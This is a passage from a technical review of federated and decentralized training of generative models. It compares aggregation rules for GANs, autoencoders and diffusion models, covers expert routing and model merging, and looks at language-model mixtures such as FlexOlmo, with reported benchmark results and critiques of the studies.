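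When clients share no images and are equally large, the averaged score is too low by the same amount everywhere, so in theory the correct mixture is still a stable solution. But when Zhang and colleagues gave each of four clients one cluster of points at a corner of a square, averaging the scores made the combined discriminator almost flat, and the generated points collapsed near the centre, where no client had data. Averaging the odds recovered all four clusters. Averaging scores works even less well when clients differ in size. If one client has 90% of the data and the other 10%, a generator that makes only the larger client's images scores 0.45 on them, and the smaller client's images can never score above 0.1.

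### Taking the highest score

Yonetani and colleagues use a different rule, the *forgiver-first update*, in which the server keeps only the highest client score for each generated image. A perfect 7 then counts as real because one client's discriminator scores it highly, even if the other four score it low.

The rule aims at a slightly different mixture from the pooled one. Because $p_j/(p_j+q)$ rises with $p_j$, the highest score belongs to the client with the highest density at that point. Yonetani and colleagues prove that the generator's best distribution is

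$$p_{\max}(x)=\frac1Z\max_jp_j(x),$$

where $Z$ makes the total equal 1. Suppose one client has classes A and B in equal numbers, and another, equally large, has B and C. Pooled data would contain 25% A, 50% B and 25% C, whereas $p_{\max}$ has a third of each. If two clients have entirely different images, $p_{\max}$ gives each of them half, even if one has 90% of the data.

The forgiver-first update protects classes concentrated at one client, even a small one, but not rare cases scattered over many clients. A pattern that makes up 1% of every hospital's scans makes up at most 1% of $p_{\max}$. Universal aggregation keeps every image at its share of the pooled data, so a small client's classes stay rare.

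Both proofs assume ideal discriminators, but Zhang and colleagues also bounded the error when the discriminators are slightly wrong. If a single discriminator's odds are off by at most a fraction $\delta$, with $\delta$ no larger than an eighth, the generator's density is off by at most $16\delta$ at every point, so a 1% error in the odds can produce an error of up to 16% in the density. With several clients the error is still proportional to $\delta$. Keeping the odds this accurate is hard when a discriminator is very confident, because scores of 0.99 and 0.999 are close but correspond to odds of 99 and 999. Zhang and colleagues add that a single $\delta$ for all clients may not be informative when some have much less data than others.

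Yonetani and colleagues found that a weighted average of the clients' scores, called *forgiver-first aggregation*, worked better than always taking the highest score. Client $j$'s weight is proportional to $e^{\lambda D_j}$, so the result is a plain average at $\lambda=0$ and approaches the maximum as $\lambda$ grows. With $\lambda=3.6$, scores of 0.667 and 0 combine to 0.61. The generator adjusts $\lambda$ during training. A larger $\lambda$ raises the combined score by an amount that depends on how much the clients' scores vary, and a penalty on $\lambda^2$ keeps it from growing without limit. In their experiments, $\lambda$ rose much more when clients had different classes than when they all had the same ones.

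The table gives the Fréchet distance (FID, lower is better) for both studies. Scores aren't comparable across datasets. In the first three rows, five clients have two classes each. In the last two, ten clients have one kind of image in common, and each also has one digit of its own.

| Data | Pooled GAN | MD-GAN | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (Yonetani and colleagues) | 19.4 | 38.4 | 19.0 (weighted scores) |
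| Clothing (Yonetani and colleagues) | 26.2 | 56.1 | 37.2 (weighted scores) |
| Colour photographs, CINIC-10 (Yonetani and colleagues) | 23.8 | 37.3 | 30.6 (weighted scores) |
| Clothing plus one handwritten digit each (Zhang and colleagues) | 8.4 | 102.0 | 24.6 (averaged odds) |
| Printed digits plus one handwritten digit each (Zhang and colleagues) | 17.6 | 69.6 | 24.7 (averaged odds) |

On the five-client digit split, the shared generator was as good as the pooled GAN, but the pooled GAN is a weak baseline. MD-GAN reached 11.9 when all five clients had all ten digits, so several discriminators can beat a single one even on identical data. On clothing and photographs, the shared generator still did worse than pooled training. Always taking the highest score gave 42.3 on the photographs, which was worse than MD-GAN, and the result ranged from 28 to 60 depending on the batch size and length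 of training.

The results also depend on the discriminators. Yonetani and colleagues used *spectral normalisation*, which limits how sharply a discriminator's score can change between similar images. Without it, the weighted rule's FID on the digit split rose from 19.0 to 74.7. *Decentralized Learning of GANs from Multi-Client Non-iid Data* (Yonetani, Takahashi and colleagues), a workshop version of the work, reports an FID of 38.9 on CIFAR-10 with two classes per client, against 56.6 for MD-GAN.

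Zhang and colleagues tested coverage more directly by training a classifier only on generated images and testing it on real ones. On the mixture of clothing and handwritten digits, the classifier reached 42.1% with averaged scores, 88.3% with averaged odds, 90.4% with a pooled GAN and 94.3% when it trained on real images. But the averaged-scores generator had the highest *Inception score* in the comparison, 4.24, while real images got 3.62. The Inception score is high when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary, and it doesn't compare the images with real ones.

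All these methods send generated images to the clients. A hospital with no tumour scans would receive artificial ones that resemble another hospital's. Tawfilis and colleagues object that generated images still reflect the distribution of the data behind them. They think nobody outside the participating clients, including the server, should see that distribution. They instead split both networks into parts so that clients and server exchange only intermediate signals, and they group clients with similar data before averaging.

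### Averaging autoencoders and sharing decoders

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its code, and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. Training pulls the codes towards a standard bell curve, so decoding random codes drawn from that curve gives new images. Clients can train VAEs with ordinary federated averaging, but clients with different images will use the same codes for different things. The client with the 0s and 1s puts 0s in the same part of the code space where the client with the 8s and 9s puts 8s, so the averaged decoder has to produce both digits from the same code.

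In *FissionVAE*, Hu, Ren and colleagues trained a shared model across ten clients that had only handwritten digits and ten that had only clothing. The averaged model generated images that looked like a mixture of digits and garments. Giving the two groups separate Gaussian priors, centred at −1 and +1, improved reconstruction of existing images, but new images still mixed the two kinds. The mixing mostly stopped once each group also had its own decoder, which the server averaged only within the group, so averaging decoder weights across the groups had caused much of the problem. The remedy requires the server to know which clients belong together, and it effectively produces two generators with a common encoder.

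*ALIGN-FL* (Gulati, Groß and Wunder, 2025) combines the clients' models without averaging them. Each client trains its own VAE and sends only the decoder to the server. The server draws random codes, decodes them with each client's decoder and trains a single VAE on all the resulting images. In the next round, clients continue with their own models instead of starting from a shared one, so no client's training overwrites what another client's model has learned.

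Gulati and colleagues tested this on the five-client digit split, using ten rounds of ten local passes each and 5,000 generated images for the server's training. FID was 148.7 for FedAvg and 81.9 for ALIGN-FL. To see whether the server's model had learned to tell digits apart, they froze its encoder, trained a linear classifier on the codes of labelled real images, and tested it on other real images. Accuracy was 74.25% for ALIGN-FL, 43.75% for FedAvg, 38.5% for FedProx and 38.75% for MOON.

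This is a large difference on the hardest kind of split, but the test is small. The images are 28 pixels wide, and the encoder has to represent ten digits using codes of only two numbers each. Gulati and colleagues didn't train a VAE on pooled data, so it's unclear how much of the missing 26 points comes from the split and how much from the small codes. Every accuracy they report is a multiple of a quarter of a point, which suggests that they tested on about 400 images. Each figure would then be uncertain by about two points, far too little to affect the comparison with FedAvg.

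They conclude that parameter averaging undermines the model when clients' data don't overlap, but their own variants only partly support this. Both variants added MOON's loss term and trained the server on generated images, and one also averaged weights. Averaging made the FID worse (99.7 against 89.6) but the accuracy better (62.75% against 52.5%). They didn't test averaging with generated images but without MOON's term, which would have been the cleanest comparison.

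Gulati and colleagues also tested a rare case that only one client held. They mixed clothing pictures into the data of the client with the 0s and 1s, making up about 5% of its images. Without privacy protection, ALIGN-FL's model generated clothing as well as digits, so it had kept a small mode from a single client. Good coverage requires this, but it is also why they built two privacy-protected variants that suppress such images.

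### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to its training images, with squared error as the loss. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. It has no class scores, so local training cannot lower the score of a class missing from a client's data the way it does in a classifier.

Clients' predictions still diverge. In the two-mode data from the discussion of Fréchet distance, suppose one client holds the numbers near −1, the other holds those near +1, and training adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a noisy value is 1, the original was probably near +1 but may have been near −1, and a model trained on the pooled data would learn to estimate it as 0.76. After long local training, one client's model estimates 1 and the other's about −1, because each has trained only on its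 own numbers. The average of these estimates is about 0, where there are no data. Federated training averages parameters rather than predictions, but the example shows why averaging more often should help.

*FedPhD* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this on CIFAR-10, with 20 clients that each had two classes, and on photographs of celebrities' faces, where each client had only one of four groups: young men, old men, young women or old women. All the federated methods in the table made the same total number of passes over the local data, and all except the two marked otherwise made five passes per round.

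| Method | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| FedAvg, identical data | 12.0 | 6.4 |
| FedAvg | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| MOON | 22.1 | 12.6 |
| FedProx | 26.5 | 16.3 |
| SCAFFOLD | 43.9 | 32.3 |
| FedAvg, one pass per round | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| FedPhD, one pass per round | 16.7 | 8.3 |

Skew doubled FedAvg's FID on CIFAR-10, and averaging the client models five times as often removed more than half of the increase. Part of the remaining gap to pooled training exists because only the pooled model used a running average of its weights over time, a standard way to improve diffusion models.

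FedPhD reduces the communication needed for frequent averaging by adding local servers between the clients and the central one. Clients exchange models with a nearby server every round, and the nearby servers exchange models with the central server every five rounds. Each client picks its server at random, with higher odds for servers where its classes would make the overall mix more even, so a client with cats and dogs tends to join a server that lacks them. This requires clients to reveal their class mix. FedPhD also removes 44% of the network's parameters. On CIFAR-10, it scored almost the same as FedAvg with one pass per round, so nearly all the gain in image quality came from averaging more often. Long and colleagues estimate that FedPhD needs 88% less communication, counting traffic to nearby servers at a tenth of the weight of traffic to the central one.

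SCAFFOLD did far worse than plain averaging, even though it corrects client drift exactly in simple examples. Long and colleagues suggest that the denoising process keeps its corrections from countering the drift adequately, but they don't test this. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on 100 clients and found that SCAFFOLD beat FedAvg in all six CIFAR-10 settings but lost to it in four of the six CIFAR-100 settings. On CIFAR-10, with two shards of sorted images per client and 15% of clients in each round, SCAFFOLD's FID was 29.7, against 39.3 for FedAvg. Each client in Long and colleagues' study had five times as many images as in Peng and colleagues', which means more local steps per round if the batches were the same size. That might explain the different results, but nobody has varied only that.

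### Correcting the average with generated images

Peng and colleagues' FedDDPM uses the clients' own generators to correct the shared one. Before federated training, each client trains a diffusion model on its own data alone, for 400 passes on CIFAR-10, and uploads it. The server generates images from each model in proportion to the client's dataset size. After each round of averaging, it trains the shared model further on these images, which cover all the classes. A shorter version, FedDDPM+, checks the shared model's FID every ten rounds. When the score stops improving, it trains the model once on the generated images and stops, after 250 to 320 rounds on CIFAR-10 instead of 600.

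FedDDPM and FedDDPM+ both beat FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD in every CIFAR-10 setting. FedDDPM+, which uses fewer resources, was slightly worse than FedDDPM in five of the six settings. The exception was the setting with two shards per client and 15% of clients per round, where FedDDPM+ had an FID of 21.5 and FedDDPM had 22.3 (lower is better).

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the server needs federated training, since it already holds generated images of everything. They trained a new model only on generated images, in the same number as the real ones. The table compares that model's FID with the FID of the generated images.

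| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the clients' separate models | 1.3 | 17.4 | 14.4 |
| FedDDPM | 1.9 | 21.7 | 17.1 |
| FedAvg | 5.8 | 35.3 | 30.7 |
| New model trained only on generated images | 4.2 | 47.3 | 49.4 |

Training only on generated images beat FedAvg on handwritten digits, as it did for ALIGN-FL, but was much worse on colour photographs, probably because the new model reproduced the errors in the generated images and added its own. So ALIGN-FL's result on digits may not carry over to harder images unless the clients' generators are very good.

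In all three columns, images taken directly from the clients' separate models, before any merging, scored best. A hundred small generators, each used in proportion to its client's data, covered CIFAR-10 better than the single model that FedDDPM made using them. This result calls for caution because Peng and colleagues computed FID against the training images, and each CIFAR-10 client trained for 400 passes on only about 500 of them. Its model may have memorised some, and copies of training images would improve the score.

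Memorisation would also matter for privacy, because the server receives every client's generator. FedDDPM therefore relies on a server that all the clients trust, and it never sends the generated images to other clients. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Long and colleagues report recall or coverage, so an FID of 24.5 could mean that the model dropped some classes or that it generated poor images of all of them.

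### Brain scans from five sites

The most realistic test so far used three-dimensional brain scans. Shaji and colleagues trained the same diffusion model twice, once federated across five sites and once on the pooled data, to generate scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. Three sites were successive phases of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), an American research programme. The other two came from a second collection, which the researchers split by scanner manufacturer. Together the sites had 7,321 labelled training scans from about 4,000 people.

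Training had two stages. An autoencoder first learned to compress each scan about eightfold, and the diffusion model then learned to generate compressed scans for a given diagnosis. In each round of federated training, every site made one pass over its data, and the server then averaged the models, weighted by each site's number of scans. The diffusion model requires the overall spread of the compressed values, which the sites supplied by sending counts, sums and sums of squares. The federated model trained for 2,000 rounds and the pooled model for 2,000 passes.

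Shaji and colleagues then generated 1,500 scans per diagnosis from each model and compared them with 1,407 real scans that neither model had trained on. They also drew a random sample of real training scans as a reference. Higher average similarity (MS-SSIM) means less variety. The last row gives the AUC of a classifier trained on real scans to recognise the intended diagnosis.

| | Federated | Pooled | Real scans |
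|---|---|---|---|
| FID (thousandths) | 1.14 | 1.84 | 0.016 |
| Similarity, healthy | 0.918 | 0.905 | 0.896 |
| Similarity, Alzheimer's | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Recognising the diagnosis, AUC | 0.934 | 0.922 | 0.920 |

The federated model's scans were closer to real ones by FID than the pooled model's and showed their diagnosis at least as clearly, but they were more similar to each other. The pooled model's scans exceeded the real scans in similarity by about 0.01 for both diagnoses, and the federated model's exceeded them by more than twice that. Shaji and colleagues call the gap moderate and not a collapse.

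According to the paper, averaging updates from different sites may pull the model towards anatomy that all the sites share, so it produces fewer of the unusual brains in the real data. Such a model can still get a better FID, because staying near typical brains can make its average features more accurate, and 90–95% of both models' FID came from the difference between average features rather than differences in spread. The paper adds that the federated autoencoder may also have contributed to the loss of variety.

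Shaji and colleagues' explanation fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a generator trained on averaged discriminator scores kept only the images common to all clients. But the cause there was the wrong formula for combining scores, and Shaji and colleagues didn't test their explanation, for instance by averaging more often or checking which brains were missing. The two training runs also differed in more than the location of the data. The pooled run used 16 processors and batches of 160 scans, so one pass took about 46 steps. Each site used two processors and batches of 20, and took 53 to 87 steps per round at the same learning rate. Batch size and the number of steps can affect both FID and variety, so some of the difference may not come from averaging.

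The third ADNI phase contributed over 1,000 training scans but none to the held-out set used as the reference for the FID. If the federated model had lost variation found only at this site, the FID would not show it.

All five sites had scans of both diagnoses, and the share of Alzheimer's scans ranged from 18% to 48%, so the study tests feature skew with only mild label skew. If one site had held all the Alzheimer's scans, the result might have been closer to the CIFAR-10 result, where FID was more than twice that of pooled training when each client had only two classes.

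## Can parts trained separately be combined instead of averaged?

Peng and colleagues got better images from a hundred clients' separate diffusion models than from the merged one, which is a reason to keep the models separate. If the models stay separate, each client trains an *expert*, a model or module that learns from one dataset only, and a *router* sets how much weight each expert gets for each input. The server never averages the experts' parameters, so one client's training can't overwrite another's. The quality of the combined output then depends on how well the router sets the weights.

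### Weighting experts by where the input came from

For diffusion models there is an exact answer. The *flow* $u(x)$ is the direction and speed with which the model moves a noisy input $x$ at one step of generation. Many training images could lie behind the same noisy input, so the best prediction is an average over all of them. If image $x_i$ produces $x$ with probability density $p(x\mid x_i)$ and calls for the flow $u(x\mid x_i)$, a model trained on pooled data should learn

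$$u(x)=\frac{\sum_i p(x\mid x_i)\,u(x\mid x_i)}{\sum_i p(x\mid x_i)}.$$

McAllister, Tancik and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Diffusion Models*, split this sum by dataset. Let $P_k(x)=\sum_{i\in k}p(x\mid x_i)$ be client $k$'s part of the denominator. Multiplying and dividing client $k$'s part of the numerator by $P_k(x)$ gives

$$u(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(x)\,u_k(x),\qquad w_k(x)=\frac{P_k(x)}{\sum_jP_j(x)},\qquad u_k(x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in k}p(x\mid x_i)\,u(x\mid x_i)}{P_k(x)}.$$

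Here $u_k(x)$ is the flow that a model trained only on client $k$'s images would learn, and $w_k(x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from client $k$'s data. The pooled flow is therefore the sum of the experts' flows, each weighted by that probability. The identity holds at every noise level and for any division of the data, even if the clients' datasets overlap or differ in size.

A one-dimensional example shows why the weights have to depend on the input. Suppose clients 1 and 2 have the same number of records, and their data follow bell curves with means −3 and 3 respectively, both with standard deviation 1. The example is easiest to work through using the *score*, the slope of the logarithm of the density, which points towards more likely values and obeys the same identity. For a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, the score at $x$ is $m-x$, so at $x=1$ the clients' scores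 are −4 and 2.

The two densities at that point are proportional to $e^{-8}$ and $e^{-2}$, so the value is about 403 times as likely to have come from client 2. The weights are 0.0025 and 0.9975, and the pooled score is

$$0.0025\times(-4)+0.9975\times2\approx1.985.$$

A generated value at 1 should move up towards client 2's data, but a fixed average of the two scores gives −1 and moves it down. At any point $x$, the fixed average is $\tfrac12(-3-x)+\tfrac12(3-x)=-x$, the score of a single bell curve around 0. A sampler that followed it would put 68% of its output between −1 and 1, where only 2.3% of the pooled data lie.

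The right weights start out closer to equal and become more one-sided as generation removes the noise. If training adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, client 2's weight at $x=1$ is only 0.65, because a noisy value of 1 could easily have come from either client. The same rule also fixes the earlier case of two clients with numbers near −1 and +1, where weights of 0.12 and 0.88 combine the clients' estimates into the pooled model's 0.76.

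### Diffusion experts on ImageNet and LAION

McAllister and colleagues tested the identity on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They grouped the images by content into eight clusters and trained a diffusion model with 895 million parameters on each, with no communication between the models. The router was a smaller network trained to predict which cluster a noisy image came from. Each expert trained on batches of 32 images and the single baseline model on batches of 256, so the total computation was almost equal.

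Jiang, Seraj and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Decentralized Diffusion Models*, repeated the comparison with smaller experts of 129 million parameters on LAION-Art, a set of 3.9 million captioned web images. The table gives the FID for both (lower is better) for different numbers of experts used at each step. The experts used were those with the largest router weights.

| | ImageNet | LAION-Art |
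|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 12.81 | 29.64 |
| Top expert only | 9.84 | 30.60 |
| Top two experts | 10.31 | 22.60 |
| All eight experts | 10.52 | 47.89 |

On ImageNet, the top expert alone beat the single model with nearly the same computation per step (334 billion operations against 308 billion). After 800,000 training steps, its FID was 6.08 and the single model's was 8.49. Together, the eight experts have eight times as many parameters as the single model, and McAllister and colleagues credit the gain to that extra capacity. The result therefore doesn't show that separate training is better in itself, but it does show that splitting the data into eight parts caused no loss that FID could detect. When both systems started from the same noise, they tended to generate similar images, as expected if they had learned the same flow.

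The identity implies that using all eight experts together should give the best result, but on LAION-Art it gave by far the worst. Villagra, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Data Alignment Governs Generation Quality in Decentralized Diffusion Models*, attribute this to experts receiving inputs unlike their training data. They analysed *Paris* (2025), an openly available system of eight experts, and found that the router's top two experts had usually been trained on the clusters closest to the partly generated image. Images made with all eight experts also differed more from those made with the top two when the experts disagreed more.

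Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the bell-curve example, an error of 10 in client 1's expert at $x=1$ would change the combined score by only 0.025, because the expert's weight there is so small. Bad predictions from distant experts should do little harm if the router's weights are accurate, so inaccurate weights are probably part of the cause. Villagra and colleagues also report that the chosen experts' predictions lie closer to the combined prediction than the others' do (3.6 degrees away, against 5.1), but this evidence is partly circular because the combined prediction is made from the chosen experts' predictions.

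### Who trains the router?

McAllister and colleagues had all the images in one place, so they could group similar ones into clusters. Experts trained on these clusters did better than experts trained on random parts of the data, whereas in federated averaging, differences between clients usually do harm. But hospitals can't choose their patients to form eight distinct clusters, and two hospitals with similar scans would train two similar experts, each on half of their combined data.

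The number of experts also mattered. On ImageNet, the top expert's FID was 12.5 with four experts, 9.9 with eight and 12.5 with sixteen. With sixteen, each expert trained on batches of only 16 images and learned poorly. In the extreme case of one expert per image, the system could only reproduce its training images.

The router is the harder part to train when clients can't share data. McAllister and colleagues train it to predict which cluster a noised image came from, which requires images from every cluster. Clients could try federated averaging instead, but the router's classes are the clients themselves, so each client would hold examples of only one class. FedAvg did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 with that split.

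McAllister and colleagues suggest training the router on images that the experts generate, so that private images don't have to be shared. They didn't test this, and the router, like ALIGN-FL's shared model, would also learn the generators' mistakes.

The experts could also be combined without a trained router. The weights depend only on how likely the input is under each client's data, so they could be computed directly if each expert could estimate this probability for its own client. *The Superposition of Diffusion Models Using the Itô Density Estimator* (2024) develops such estimates, which a diffusion model can compute while it generates an image, and uses them to combine pretrained models without retraining. One of its methods aims for images that are likely under at least one of the models (a logical "or"), which is needed to cover every client's data. Each expert's estimates would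 have to stay accurate on inputs unlike its own data, because it should get almost no weight on those inputs.

Keeping the experts separate also lets a client withdraw its data. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues derived an earlier version of the identity for this purpose in *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models* (2023). They split fine-grained image datasets into eight parts, trained a model on each and combined the models during generation. The combined models' FID was within 10% of the FID of a single model trained on all the data. Removing data from one part took an eighth of the usual retraining, because only one of the eight models had been trained on that data.

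### Merging the weights of language models

Owners can also combine the parts of a language model without a router by averaging the trained weights once, at the end. This is *model merging*, and it amounts to federated averaging with a single, very long round. The two networks that McMahan and colleagues averaged successfully had trained on only 600 images each, and longer training moves the copies further apart.

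Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) show in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that averaging can fail after a long round of separate training. They trained separate specialists in maths, code, tool use and safety from the same finished 7-billion-parameter model. The starting model scored 31.3 on average over seven kinds of task, but the average of the specialists' weights scored only 6.5. The drop seems to have come from an intermediate stage in which some specialists were trained on large amounts of text from their own field. When every specialist skipped that stage, the merged model scored 36.9, better than the starting model but far below the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything.

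Choosing better averaging weights doesn't help enough. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) tried a range of ratios between two specialists and found that a gain in one field always lowered performance in the other. When the paper merged a model that gives short answers with one that reasons at length, the result kept only one of the two behaviors. Models that had each trained on a mixture of both kinds of data merged well at many ratios. This is little help for clients with disjoint data, because each would need some of the other's data to train on a mixture.

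Morrison and colleagues' own method keeps the specialists' main components separate and scored 49.1, close to full retraining. It builds on FlexOlmo.

### How FlexOlmo works

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo*, a language model, to learn from datasets whose owners never share them or train at the same time. It is a *mixture of experts*, a common design in which some of the network's layers have several alternative versions, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Like most language models, FlexOlmo is a transformer, a network made of blocks that each have an attention layer, which lets tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token by itself. FlexOlmo's experts are alternative feed-forward layers, and they all share the same attention layers.

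Shi and colleagues first train an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text. Every data owner downloads this model, copies its feed-forward layers, and trains the copy on private data, for 50 billion tokens in the experiments. The original feed-forward layers and the attention layers stay frozen. The copy, called the private expert, always runs alongside the original feed-forward layers during training, so it learns to complement them. All the owners train against the same public *anchor*, which keeps their experts compatible even though the experts are never trained together.

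The owner also trains one row of the router. Each expert $i$ has a *router embedding* $r_i$, a vector the same length as the network's internal representation $x$ of a token, and the expert's score for that token is $r_i\cdot x$. A separate pretrained network embeds many documents from the owner's data, and $r_i$ starts as the average of those embeddings, then trains along with the expert. The public expert's embedding stays frozen for everyone. To build the combined model, the server gathers the experts and stacks their embeddings as the rows of the router. For each token, the model runs the highest-scoring experts, four out of eight in the largest version, and sums their outputs using weights that depend on their scores.

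At this point, each private expert has competed only with the public expert, not with other private experts. This matters more as the number of experts grows. If each of seven private experts wrongly outscored the public expert on 10% of ordinary tokens, independently of the others, at least one would do so on 52% of them. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative *bias* to every private expert's score, so it must beat the public expert by a margin.

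In an optional last step, each owner trains a small classifier to tell its private data from public data and uses it to find the public documents most similar to the private ones. The server can then tune the router embeddings on these documents without seeing any private text.

### What FlexOlmo gains

Shi and colleagues simulated seven closed datasets: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. The table compares the public model, the best of the seven specialists on each task, Branch-Train-Merge and FlexOlmo. Branch-Train-Merge runs complete specialist models and averages their output probabilities, with more weight on models that find the input likely. Here it used the best two models for each input. The last row is the average over all eleven groups of tasks, including some that the table omits.

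| Task | Public model | Best specialist | Branch-Train-Merge | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8.2 | 53.1 (maths) | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 (code) | 24.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 (creative writing) | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 (news) | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 (educational text) | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 26.2 | 27.0 (educational text) | 28.3 | 30.9 |
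| Free-form answers (GEN5) | 58.8 | 52.1 (educational text) | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| Average | 42.4 | 41.8 (maths) | 47.6 | 52.4 |

FlexOlmo's average was ten points above the public model's and about five above Branch-Train-Merge's, the best earlier method. Nearly two thirds of the ten points come from maths, code and poems, where the public model was weak and one dataset supplied what was missing. The combined model therefore covers the union of the clients' modes, although it didn't quite match the specialist on any of the three tasks. Data owners can also withdraw their experts. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, news writing got worse and other tasks hardly changed.

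The exam questions are more relevant to whether a combined model captures variation that no single client holds. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the best specialist scored only 0.6 points above the public model, but the combination scored 4.5 points above it. On free-form answers, every specialist did worse than the public model, but the combination did slightly better. Shi and colleagues attribute this to FlexOlmo's ability to use different experts for different tokens and layers.

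Part of FlexOlmo's gain may have a simpler explanation. Branch-Train-Merge, which combines only the final outputs, scored 59.4 on MMLU, which is most of the same gain. MMLU's subjects differ a lot, and a specialist that is better on some and worse on others can have the same average as the public model and still be useful to a system that uses it only where it is better. FlexOlmo is also larger, with 20 billion parameters active for each token, against 7 billion in the public model. But on the harder exam questions, FlexOlmo gained more than twice as much as Branch-Train-Merge, so combining experts inside the network probably does help. None of these tasks tests whether the model can combine skills from two datasets in a single answer, which experts trained separately may fail to do.

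A smaller experiment with four datasets (public text, maths, educational text and code) compared FlexOlmo with pooled training. FlexOlmo scored 47.8 and the public model 36.9. A mixture of experts trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation, which was enough for only half of the data, and 51.5 with twice the computation and all of the data. For owners who are short of data, as most hospitals are, 51.5 is the relevant comparison, and FlexOlmo achieved three quarters of that model's gain over the public model.

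### Experts that drift

FlexOlmo's design only partly addresses two weaknesses: experts that grow apart from one another, and a router that has never been trained to compare them. Two methods from 2026 also address them. *DISTMOE* (Singha, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images, using five public datasets of such questions to stand in for private clients.

They start by rewriting the combined output. Let $h_{\text{pub}}$ be the public expert's output for a token, $h_m$ client $m$'s output and $\alpha_m$ its weight. Because all the weights, including the public one, add up to 1, the mixture equals

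$$h_{\text{pub}}+\sum_m\alpha_m(h_m-h_{\text{pub}}).$$

In FlexOlmo, each private expert adds a *residual*, its difference from the public expert. If two experts both have a weight of 0.2 but one has residuals of length 1 and the other of length 5, the second moves the output five times as far, whether or not it is better at answering the question. FlexOlmo's training doesn't constrain the residuals to a common scale.

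DistMoE adds a second training stage after each client has trained its expert. The client freezes the expert, puts a small linear layer on top, and trains that layer and the client's part of the router on a mixture of its own data and a little public data. An extra loss term pushes every client's residuals towards the same standard bell curve. No client needs another's data. Before this stage, the largest client's typical residual was 1.58 times the smallest's, and afterwards it was 1.02 times. Nearly all of this reduction came from the linear layer, with little from the extra loss term.

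Router scores from different clients also can't be compared directly. Adding the same number to all of a softmax's scores leaves its weights unchanged, so a client's scores are meaningful only relative to its own public score. Suppose one client's router gives the public expert 5 and its private expert 6, while another's gives 1 and 3. The first private expert has the higher raw score, but the second is further above its client's public score, by 2 instead of 1. This matters in DistMoE because each client retrains its own copy of the public score. Subtracting the public score during use raised the result on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, from 80.5 to 82.2, but slightly lowered the result on questions about text in images.

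The gains in accuracy depend on the underlying model. With a language model of 1.8 billion parameters, DistMoE improved on FlexOlmo's first-stage recipe by about one point or less on the four question-answering tests. On GQA, a test of reasoning about scenes, DistMoE scored 55.4, FlexOlmo's recipe 54.3 and joint training 57.3. With a 2.7-billion-parameter model the gains were larger, up to 3.6 points on science questions and 5.5 on POPE. But DistMoE's POPE score of 80.5 only matched what the public model had scored before any client trained, so there the calibration prevented damage and added no skill. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended requests about images, the public model scored higher than DistMoE, 73.3 against 55.9.

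Routing also remained imperfect. When Singha and colleagues removed the expert trained on TextVQA, a collection of questions about text in images, the smaller model's accuracy on TextVQA rose from 42.7% to 45.2%. Removing the GQA expert lowered accuracy on GQA by 12 points, as expected.

### Routers that learn from public stand-ins

*MetaMoE*, by Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), concentrates on the router. FlexOlmo's optional tuning uses the public documents that most resemble an owner's data, and these tend to resemble one another too, so the router sees only a narrow part of each field. MetaMoE selects documents that are relevant and also different from each other. For a set of two documents with relevance $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$, its criterion is

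$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-s^2).$$

Two near-duplicate documents with relevance 0.9 each and similarity 0.95 score 0.06. If the second document instead has relevance 0.6 and similarity 0.3 to the first, the pair scores 0.27 and is preferred. For larger sets, the determinant of the similarity matrix replaces the last factor, which is one minus the squared similarity. Each client picks 500 public examples this way and trains its expert on them along with its private data, so the expert has already been trained on the examples the server will use to train the router. The router also uses the whole input, because the same word can call for different experts in different texts.

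In one test, the clients held photographs of pets, photographs of flowers and satellite images, and all the public examples came from ImageNet. Average accuracy was 79.4% after averaging the experts' weights, 93.5% with FlexOlmo, 96.2% with MetaMoE and 96.8% for a mixture trained on all the private data together. Most of MetaMoE's improvement over FlexOlmo came from the flowers, where accuracy rose from 89.4% to 97.1%. Experts trained only on the public examples did much worse, so the public data can train the router but can't replace the private data.

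The second test used three collections of common-sense questions, which are much harder to tell apart than flowers and satellite images. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, MetaMoE reached 81.6% and joint training 81.3%. Plain averaging of the weights reached 80.5%, well ahead of FlexOlmo's 77.5%. It seems that when clients' data are alike and their training is short, averaging loses little and a poor router can do more harm.

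### A common starting point

All these language-model methods depend on a public model that every client accepts before training begins. When Shi and colleagues trained experts without the frozen public expert alongside them, the combined model's average fell from 46.7 to 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9. If the public model improves later, every owner has to retrain its expert. DistMoE's second stage also works best with a sample of the public model's training data, which developers don't always publish with the weights.

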